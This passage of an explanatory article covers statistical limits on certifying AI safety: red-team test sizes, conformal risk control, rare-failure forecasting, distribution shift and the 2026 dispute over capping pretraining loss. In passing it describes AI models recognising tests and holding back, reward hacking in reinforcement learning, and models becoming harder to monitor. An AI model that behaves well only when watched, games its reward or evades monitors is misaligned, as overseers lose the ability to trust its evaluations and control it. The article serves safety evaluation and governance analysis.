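The last row is from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the number of tests needed for ordinary software. If a proof covers all but one ten-thousandth of the inputs, testers need only about 300,000 runs without a failure on the remaining inputs, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

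The 59 in the first row is also the number of readings needed for a 95/95 tolerance limit, a value that we can be 95% confident lies above at least 95% of the population. The highest of 59 independent readings is such a limit, because the chance that all 59 fall in the lower 95% of the population is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Lower confidence needs fewer trials, and *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests simulated robots, gives about 45 for 90% confidence.

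Common safety tests for language models are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines sets of prompts that testers use to try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. No harmful answers to 520 prompts would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The largest set it reviewed had 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. These tests are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a popular model receives billions of requests, so much rarer failures also matter.

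The bound also depends on how the testers chose and counted their trials. If they ran up to three series of 59 trials and reported only one with no failures, a model that fails 5% of the time would pass about 14% of the time instead of 5%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance, or by using a bound that stays valid whenever they stop, which takes somewhat more trials.

Published results often omit information needed for the calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited one result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result covered repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's evaluation allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these counts is a number of independent trials. A reported rate of 0% without a total is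 even less informative, since four failures in a thousand trials also round to 0%.

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard, and testing several separately can lower the bound on the risk that they all fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes such a bound for systems that fail only when all of their components fail. If a dangerous request gets through only when two filters both miss it, and each filter has passed all 1,500 of its tests, the evaluator may add the tests together. The 95% upper bound for the pair is then 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two separate bounds of 1 in 500 would give 1 in 250,000, but that figure is valid only if the filters fail independently, which separate tests can't show.

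### The cyber-range trigger

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a safeguard trigger for the simulated 32-step attack. Evaluators would fix the number of runs in advance and give the model 100 million tokens for each. The trigger would fire when the lower confidence bound on the model's completion rate was above zero. Anterola and colleagues use a confidence bound so that the outcome won't depend on "a single noisy draw".

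It still does. With no completions, the lower bound is zero by definition. With one completion in ten runs, the lower end of the 95% interval solves

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives p = 0.25%. That is small, but it is above zero, and so is the lower bound after one success in any number of runs at any level of confidence. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success". This is logical as far as it goes, because a model that can't complete the attack never will. The confidence bound just adds nothing to it, and no protection against a grading error that records a success by mistake.

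A model that completes no runs may still be dangerous. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 31%. Anterola and colleagues list models with this result as having a success rate below 5%. Supporting that figure would take 72 runs without a success using the same two-sided interval, or 59 using a one-sided bound. Success counts from ten runs per model are also weak evidence of a difference between models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten and GPT-5.5 completed two of ten. If both had the same underlying rate, two successes in the twenty runs would both fall to GPT-5.5 about one time in four. The average number of steps completed, 16 against 22, is better evidence of a difference because it includes partial progress in each run.

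The number of runs effectively becomes the threshold.

| True completion rate | Chance that the trigger fires in 10 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would choose a small number of runs and register it in advance, as the proposal requires. Evaluators could instead use the upper bound on the rate, so that safeguards apply unless they can show that the rate is below, say, 5%. That would take 59 clean runs and about 6 billion tokens, and it would give developers a reason to pay for more runs rather than fewer. Anterola and colleagues give the benefit of the margin to the developer, as the police give it to the driver in the speed-limit example, but this is harder to justify when other people bear the risk.

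### Conformal risk control

The bounds so far apply to a system whose settings the developer has already fixed, whereas conformal risk control is a method for choosing a setting. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed the method for image and language software in *Conformal Risk Control*, but a filter that blocks dangerous requests makes a simple example.

The filter gives each request a danger score, and the developer has to choose how strict it should be. Call the strictness λ, so that a higher λ blocks more. The developer first defines a loss, which here is 1 if a dangerous request gets through and 0 if the filter blocks it. The method requires that the loss never rises as λ rises. Next comes a calibration set of n requests that experts have judged dangerous. For each λ, the developer calculates the average loss on this set, R(λ), and then picks the smallest λ that satisfies

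(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target and B is the largest possible loss. For a loss of 0 or 1, this simplifies to

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 requests and a target of 5%, the filter may miss nine.

The added 1 stands for the next request, which the formula counts as a miss. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration requests and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next request is then as likely to be hard as any in the set, so its expected loss equals the average over all n + 1. The formula keeps that average at or below the target even in the worst case. The argument does not depend on the shape of a distribution or on how the filter works, which is an advantage over the lognormal curves of the AI example.

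A low target miss rate requires a large calibration set, however good the filter is. If the target is 1 in 10,000 and the filter misses nothing in n calibration cases, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 1/10,000, so n must be at least 9,999. With fewer cases, the method falls back on the strictest setting. If the loss is measured in dollars, the number of cases needed grows with the largest possible loss. Limiting the average loss to $1 million per release, when a release could cost $1 billion, requires records from at least 999 comparable releases.

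The 9,999 is also only a third of what the binomial bound would require, because conformal risk control guarantees less. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so a developer with an unlucky calibration set can exceed the target on every later day. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks tumours in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the tumour. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though seldom by much.

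The other assumptions can fail too. A stricter filter might lead people to disguise their requests, so that more harm gets through, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk can then exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the requirement that stricter settings never increase harm, provided the chosen setting barely changes when one case is removed from the calibration set. Failures of exchangeability are harder to handle, because people who study a filter to beat it don't send requests that resemble last year's. Researchers have nevertheless developed versions of the method for changing data, such as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023).

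### Learn then Test

A developer that sets a limit once and keeps it for a year would rather have a guarantee about that particular limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides one by trying to reject, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its risk is too high.

1. List the candidate settings. For each, the hypothesis is that its true risk is above the target α.
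2. Calculate a p-value for each from the calibration data, which is a bound on the probability of results this good if the hypothesis were true.
3. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough, after allowing for the number of settings tested.

The simplest allowance, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error δ by the number of settings. A developer can avoid dividing δ by testing settings in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first one that fails. Either way, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting meets the target, so the developer can choose the most convenient one. The loss no longer has to fall steadily as settings get stricter, but the calibration cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as later use, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

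The filter example shows how much more the stronger guarantee requires. The target is 5%, and Learn then Test uses 95% confidence. The figures use exact binomial probabilities.

| Method | Misses allowed among 199 requests | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 19 |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 4 | 59 |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni with 20 settings | 2 | 117 |

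The 59 is the same as in the tolerance limit, because it answers the same question.

Researchers have begun to apply both methods to language models. *CARE* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements in medical summaries and Learn then Test to limit omissions, which depend on two settings at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a sequential test that can stop early to bound how often a model's accepted answers are false. It also shows that accepting only the answers in which a model appears confident does not in general guarantee any particular error rate. In both cases calibration data are fairly easy to collect because the errors are frequent and people can check them, whereas successful misuse of a model for a serious attack is neither frequent nor something people can check.

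### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Sampling a rare failure directly takes too many trials, so some researchers extrapolate from less rare ones. Because a model's answers vary, a request it refuses a thousand times may still succeed on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability p of a harmful answer to each request, takes the ten highest values, and fits a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of how rare a request with a probability that high is. Extreme value theory, which also underlies the Gumbel distribution for snow and wind, gives reasons to expect a straight line far enough into the tail.

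Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The line predicts a chance of about 1 in 15,000 for the worst in 10,000 requests, and about 1 in 3,000 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a lognormal curve fitted to the same data were too low 72% of the time. As with the strength of materials, the answer depends on the choice of curve, but here the researchers could check it because they had also generated the larger set.

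The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of over 3,000 on average. A developer would need a very large margin to cover such errors. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the test requests.

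Estimating p for each request normally takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. It samples from a modified model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweights the results to recover the original model's rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take 10 to 20 times as many. Such small probabilities matter when requests are repeated many times. In the paper, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

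Wording also had a large effect. For one request, the estimated probability was about 1 in 7 million, but the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 1 in 700. A developer that tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the worst rewording by a factor of 10,000. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case in a held-out set of rewordings, but they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. Predicting the worst case for a new kind of request would be harder. Their method also needs access to the model's internal weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

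Reweighting can fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if the modified model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original produces, the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with methods that search for inputs that cause a failure. For the rarest failures, they often find no such inputs and return an estimate of zero. The second paper instead splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 1 in 100 million is the product of eight steps of 1 in 10, and each step needs only a modest sample. Partial safety factors work on the same principle, but splitting a rare event requires the analyst to find a scale on which the model moves gradually towards the failure.

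*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous approach, which searches the tree of possible answers to a request and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If the judge of harm is right, the true probability of a harmful answer is at least this total. The method can therefore prove that a model exceeds a risk limit, but it cannot prove that the model is safe.

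### Cautious use of prior beliefs

Engineers who know the scatter from experience need fewer tests, and software evaluators have looked for a similar way to reduce testing. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with prior beliefs, but this normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the most pessimistic result.

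Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, before any tests, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. In the most pessimistic prior that fits, the system fails either exactly once in 10,000 uses, with probability 0.8, or just over once in 1,000, with probability 0.2. After n clean trials, the confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

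which reaches 95% after about 1,730 trials. The binomial bound needed 2,995. If the assessor is 90% confident at the start, 830 trials are enough, but at 50% it takes 3,270, more than with no prior belief at all. The saving therefore comes entirely from the belief, and someone has to defend it.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the chance that software will run without failure in future, again taking the worst case over a collection of assumptions. Applications to language models are scarce. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related method that works with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. The initial belief could come from a safety case, a structured argument that some developers prepare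 before release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries to express confidence in such an argument as a probability, using the claim that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks.

The same arithmetic shows where more tests stop helping. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident at the start that a model is safe, and allows a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave well in every one. However many clean trials follow, the chance that the model is dangerous can't fall below

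0.2 × 0.05 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05)

or about 1.2%. A developer that wanted a 1 in 1,000 chance of false clearance could never reach it by running the same tests again.

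## What happens to a limit when conditions change?

Every method described so far, from partial factors to conformal risk control, relies on later cases resembling the ones that supplied the data. When later cases differ, statisticians call it distribution shift. Whether a larger safety factor protects against it depends on what has changed.

### Four ways for conditions to change

In the example with a dangerous level of 160 hours, a model with a measured time horizon of 19 hours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being beyond that level. This assumed that scores are unbiased and that the errors have a combined scatter of 0.69 on a logarithmic scale.

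The chance of false clearance can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if the models and tests stay the same. Suppose scores are unbiased for most uses of a model but understate its ability in chemistry by a factor of two. The chance of false clearance is then about 1 in 50 for chemistry. If chemistry makes up 2% of the uses for which a developer clears its models, the overall chance is about 1 in 740. If that share grows to half, the overall chance is 1 in 100. A larger safety factor that halves the limit would bring even chemistry back to 1 in 1,000, but it offers no such assurance for a use that never appeared in the data.

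The link between the indicator and harm can change for every use at once, for example when a new training method produces abilities that the test doesn't detect. If scores then understate ability by a factor of two, the chance of false clearance rises to about 1 in 50. The same happens if the test stays accurate but the dangerous level falls from 160 hours to 80, perhaps because cheap laboratory equipment lets attackers use a weaker model. A larger safety factor helps only if someone can estimate how much the link might change. If the understatement doubles every year, an extra factor of two offsets one year of change.

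Large errors can also become more common while the average error stays the same. If the total scatter rises from 0.69 to 1.0 and the factor stays the same, the chance of false clearance rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 60. A larger factor can in principle correct for this, but it has to grow quickly with the scatter. The factor that keeps the chance at 1 in 1,000 is exp(3.09σ), where σ is the total scatter. It is 8.4 at a scatter of 0.69, 22 at 1.0 and about 480 at 2.0. With a factor of 480, the highest permitted measurement is 20 minutes.

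Finally, people or models may adapt to the limit itself. If a developer can halve a model's score without weakening the model, one that would have measured 38 hours measures 19 and passes. A model that recognises tests and holds back has the same effect. If the limit is cut to 9.5 hours, the developer has to lower the score by a factor of four instead of two. If that is easy, the larger safety factor achieves nothing, and it gives developers who used to pass honestly a reason to start manipulating their scores.

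| What changes | Chance of false clearance at 19 hours | Does a larger factor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases: chemistry grows from 2% of uses to half | From 1 in 740 to 1 in 100 | Yes, if the data included every kind of case |
| Link to harm: scores understate ability twofold | 1 in 50 | Only if someone can bound the change |
| Tails: scatter of 1.0 instead of 0.69 | 1 in 60 | Yes, at a steeply rising cost |
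| Adaptation: a developer halves its score | 1 in 50 | Hardly, if adapting again is cheap |

A developer can detect some of these changes by comparing scores with real work again. At the usual 5% significance level, seven independent comparisons would detect a twofold understatement about four times in five. The developer would need about 23 to detect the wider scatter equally reliably.

### Growth between tests

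Unlike a release limit, which applies to a finished model, a development limit applies to a model that may keep improving until the next test. In the example, the developer can allow for this by dividing the limit by the expected growth factor. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor is 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

| Time between tests | Growth at the recent pace | Highest permitted measurement | Growth if the pace rises by 90% | Highest permitted measurement |
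|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 16 hours | 1.4 times | 13 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 11 hours | 3.0 times | 6.3 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 6.0 hours | 9.0 times | 2.1 hours |

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

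A developer that tested every six months and planned for the recent pace would set its limit at 6 hours. If the pace then rose by 90%, a model that had just passed would have about a 1 in 18 chance of being beyond the dangerous level by the next test. With monthly tests, the same increase would raise the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 440. Frequent tests reduce the effect of a wrong forecast because less time passes before the next test.

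### A proposal to limit training loss

Two AI companies argued in public about perplexity, an indicator whose link to ability had already changed. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

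The measure has advantages, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, lists those Pachocki gives. One number covers a wide range of abilities, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

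*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

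That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses for METR the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. A further fall of 0.03 to 0.05 would take between two and a half and four months at the new pace, compared with about one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. A developer that had left room for six months of progress at the old pace would have used it up in less than four weeks at the new one.

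The size of the speed-up is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. Its figures for Anthropic's models show a smaller change, with the loss falling 1.7 times as fast between February 2025 and November 2026 as in the previous two years. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

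Pachocki's post names four difficulties, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an assessment from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- They are detached from evaluations that people can act on.
- They miss progress outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low they can go.

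Comparing loss across companies is hard partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one company splits a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 1,700 tokens with an average of 0.65. The second company's model appears better, but its total loss is higher, at 1,105 against 1,040. Dividing the total by the number of characters fixes this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

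Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. If a model becomes more confident without a large enough rise in accuracy, its perplexity gets worse. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a model that is 80% sure of every answer and gets eight right has a loss of 0.50. A model that is 99.9% sure of every answer and gets nine right has a loss of 0.69, nearly all of it from the one wrong answer.

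### Equal loss, unequal ability

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

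| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and passed o3, the more capable of the two, so it would have restricted one model needlessly and wrongly cleared the other.

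A safety margin would not have helped much. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. An analyst extrapolating from those two models alone would have expected a score of 149 at a loss of about 0.84. To stop o3, which had a loss of 0.902, the limit would have needed a margin of 0.06. It would then also have stopped GPT-4.5 and barely passed GPT-4o. No margin could stop o3 and still pass GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss.

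Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and turned to reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. For most of that time, a limit on loss would have registered almost none of the models' large improvement. The relationship between loss and capability changed again in 2026, when loss fell several times faster than before but, as METR observed, capability scores did not accelerate to the same degree.

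Limits on computing power have had a similar problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that, as long as scale was the main driver of ability, regulators could track companies' use of chips and energy and roughly predict a new model's abilities from it. The California and New York laws on catastrophic risk use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to define frontier models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

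Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, which amounts to an extra safety factor of ten. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by three quarters each year (a rate assumed here for illustration), that factor would last about twenty months.

### A steady drift and a sudden jump

If the relationship between loss and ability changed at a steady rate, a limit could allow for it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its pretraining loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that gain would have continued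 under a fixed limit on loss.

The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes Ord's concern about code less serious, at least for open models. If the figures also apply to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so it would need an expiry date. If danger began 14 points above today's best model, models would reach that level in about one year without the cap and about two years with it, or about nineteen months with it at the upper end of Ivanov's interval.

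However, all 19 models came after the first reasoning models, so the data leave out the change that caused the most trouble. On Anthropic's similar scale, the gain of 22 points in the eleven months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) is more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. An allowance based on a period of steady drift would have been far too small to cover this gain.

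### How to make a model look worse

Even if the link had been stable, a limit on loss would give developers a reason to break it. A developer could stay within the limit by making a model's score worse, which is usually easier than improving it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because −ln(p) goes to infinity as p goes to zero.

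A developer could also hide progress more subtly by mixing a model's predictions with 10% random noise, spread evenly over all possible tokens. Each probability p becomes roughly 0.9p, so the loss rises by up to 0.105, but the order of the candidates for the next token stays the same. At the recent pace, this would hide about eight months of progress. An auditor with access to the model could subtract the noise, but some other changes are harder to undo. 机器之心 lists several that Kaplan mentions, including a different schedule for the last part of training, additional training goals, and methods that don't predict the next token at all.

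Some of these methods have legitimate uses, so intent is hard to prove. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because it works better, and its loss would then no longer measure the same thing. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company might have hidden.

Kaplan argues that the most important consideration is how much a company would lose by cheating. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making that figure worse. To lower a finished model's capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This is a good test for any proposed indicator, but it favours the finished model too much when a company keeps its strongest model for internal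 use, where no customers would notice a weak score.

Davidmanheim takes a more favourable view in the comments on the original post, saying that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known dataset. Auditors could guard against such sabotage by keeping the test text secret and replacing it often.

### Would an imperfect limit be better than none?

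Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but would still welcome the limit. They analyse a simple version, in which companies don't train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They expect outsiders to notice the worst gaming, and companies could then amend the standard. They think progress outside pretraining makes the limit incomplete, but that agreeing on a first limit would make it easier to add others.

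Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about what happens when the limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't use in large models. If a company then broke the limit, or if someone stole the algorithms, AI ability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They note that nearly all proposals for slowing AI have this problem, and that a delay is still worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

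The argument depends on the limit slowing progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss a wider limit on the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They require that it still work if companies relabel their activities to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless research as advancing capabilities than miss research that does.

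Kaplan makes a stronger objection, that a cap on loss could increase the danger. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue its score instead of the intended task. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's evidence from four models that went through the later stages of training together. Scores on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, improved with each increase in model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

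Four models from one company are weak support for a general rule, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the one most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its good score. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the claim that a cap on pretraining alone would be the greater risk is a judgement.

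Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds three measures: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how far people remain involved. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test the strongest unreleased models, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to. A company would also wait some days after training a new model before using it to research more capable AI. Lorica similarly thinks AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

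Using several indicators together would have caught o3, because its capability score rose even though its loss did not. It would also cause more false alarms. If each of the four measures wrongly signalled danger 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 19% of the time. Kaplan hasn't proposed levels at which any of the measures should halt development, so the combination is a list of things to watch and not yet an operating limit.

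### Snow, wind and lorries

Changing conditions are a problem for structural codes too, because their wind and snow maps are based on past weather. A fifty-year load estimated from old records is a good guide only if the climate stays roughly the same. In the earlier snow example, the heaviest load in fifty years had a scatter of 20% and a 1 in 260 chance of exceeding its design value. If all snow loads became 10% heavier, that chance would rise to about 1 in 90, and the old fifty-year load would occur about every thirty years. Increasing the scatter from 20% to 25%, with the same average, would have nearly the same effect on the design value. Averages and extremes can also change by different amounts. For example, warmer winters can reduce total snowfall more than they reduce the heaviest falls.

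Engineers would be slow to notice such a change. Yearly snow maxima vary so much that in this example a 10% rise would be only about one standard error, even with fifty years of records before the change and fifty after it. Pooling many weather stations helps, but neighbouring stations record the same storms.

Some hidden reserves give committees time to respond when loads rise. Formichi and colleagues found that the wind and snow maps of several European countries overstate the loads. Designs met the Eurocodes' target reliability once this was taken into account; otherwise, the partial factors seemed to need an unjustified increase. If a map overstates the load by 10%, the load can rise by 10% before the map understates it. But if a committee counts the overstatement towards today's target, none of it is left for climate change.

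Traffic loads also grow. American designers designed bridges for a standard truck dating from 1944 for about half a century before a heavier load model replaced it. If the heaviest vehicles gained only 0.5% a year, they would be 45% heavier at the end of a bridge's 75-year life. That growth would effectively reduce the live load factor of 1.60 that Nowak and Iatsko recommended for steel girders to about 1.10.

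Code committees respond to such changes by revising maps and load models. They can also add an explicit allowance for expected growth, and owners can reassess old structures. All of this takes time. The first European code dates from 2002, and Britain will withdraw it only in 2028. A revised code does not strengthen existing structures, though a road authority can post a lower weight limit on a bridge that is no longer adequate for its traffic. This pace suits loads that change by a few per cent in a decade, but AI time horizons would grow tenfold in a year at the recent rate.

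Structural loads also have the advantage that they generally don't respond to the limit. Weather may drift, but changing a safety factor doesn't make snow heavier, so an engineer can treat the drift as one more uncertain quantity. Traffic is a partial exception, since hauliers may send heavier lorries over a stronger bridge. But authorities can weigh the lorries and fine the owners, and a lorry can't alter its own reading on the scales.

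### Conformal methods for changing data

Statisticians have adapted conformal risk control, the method that sets a filter's strictness from a set of past requests, to several kinds of shift. Weighted methods deal with a change in the mix of cases. They give each past case the weight

w = share of this kind of case in future use / its share in the past data

and then apply the usual formula to the weighted cases. Take 199 dangerous requests, of which 179 are in plain language and 20 in code. At its current setting, the filter misses four plain requests and five coded ones, which just meets the 5% target. Now suppose the share of coded requests rises from about 10% to 50%. Each coded request then counts about five times, each plain one about 0.56 times, and the expected miss rate is about 14%.

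To return to 5%, the developer has to choose a stricter setting, at which the filter might miss nine plain requests and no coded ones. The 199 requests now provide only about as much information as 72 equally weighted ones, because so much of the weight falls on the 20 coded requests.

Calculating the weights requires an estimate of the new mix, which a developer can get from recent requests without knowing which ones the filter missed. Each kind of future request must also have appeared in the past data, since a kind with a past share of zero would need an infinite weight. Finally, the weighting assumes that only the mix changes, so a coded request, for example, is no harder to catch and no more harmful than before.

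Adaptive methods avoid having to describe the shift and correct the setting after each outcome. If λ is the filter's strictness, from 0 to 1, the rule is

new λ = old λ + γ × (error − target)

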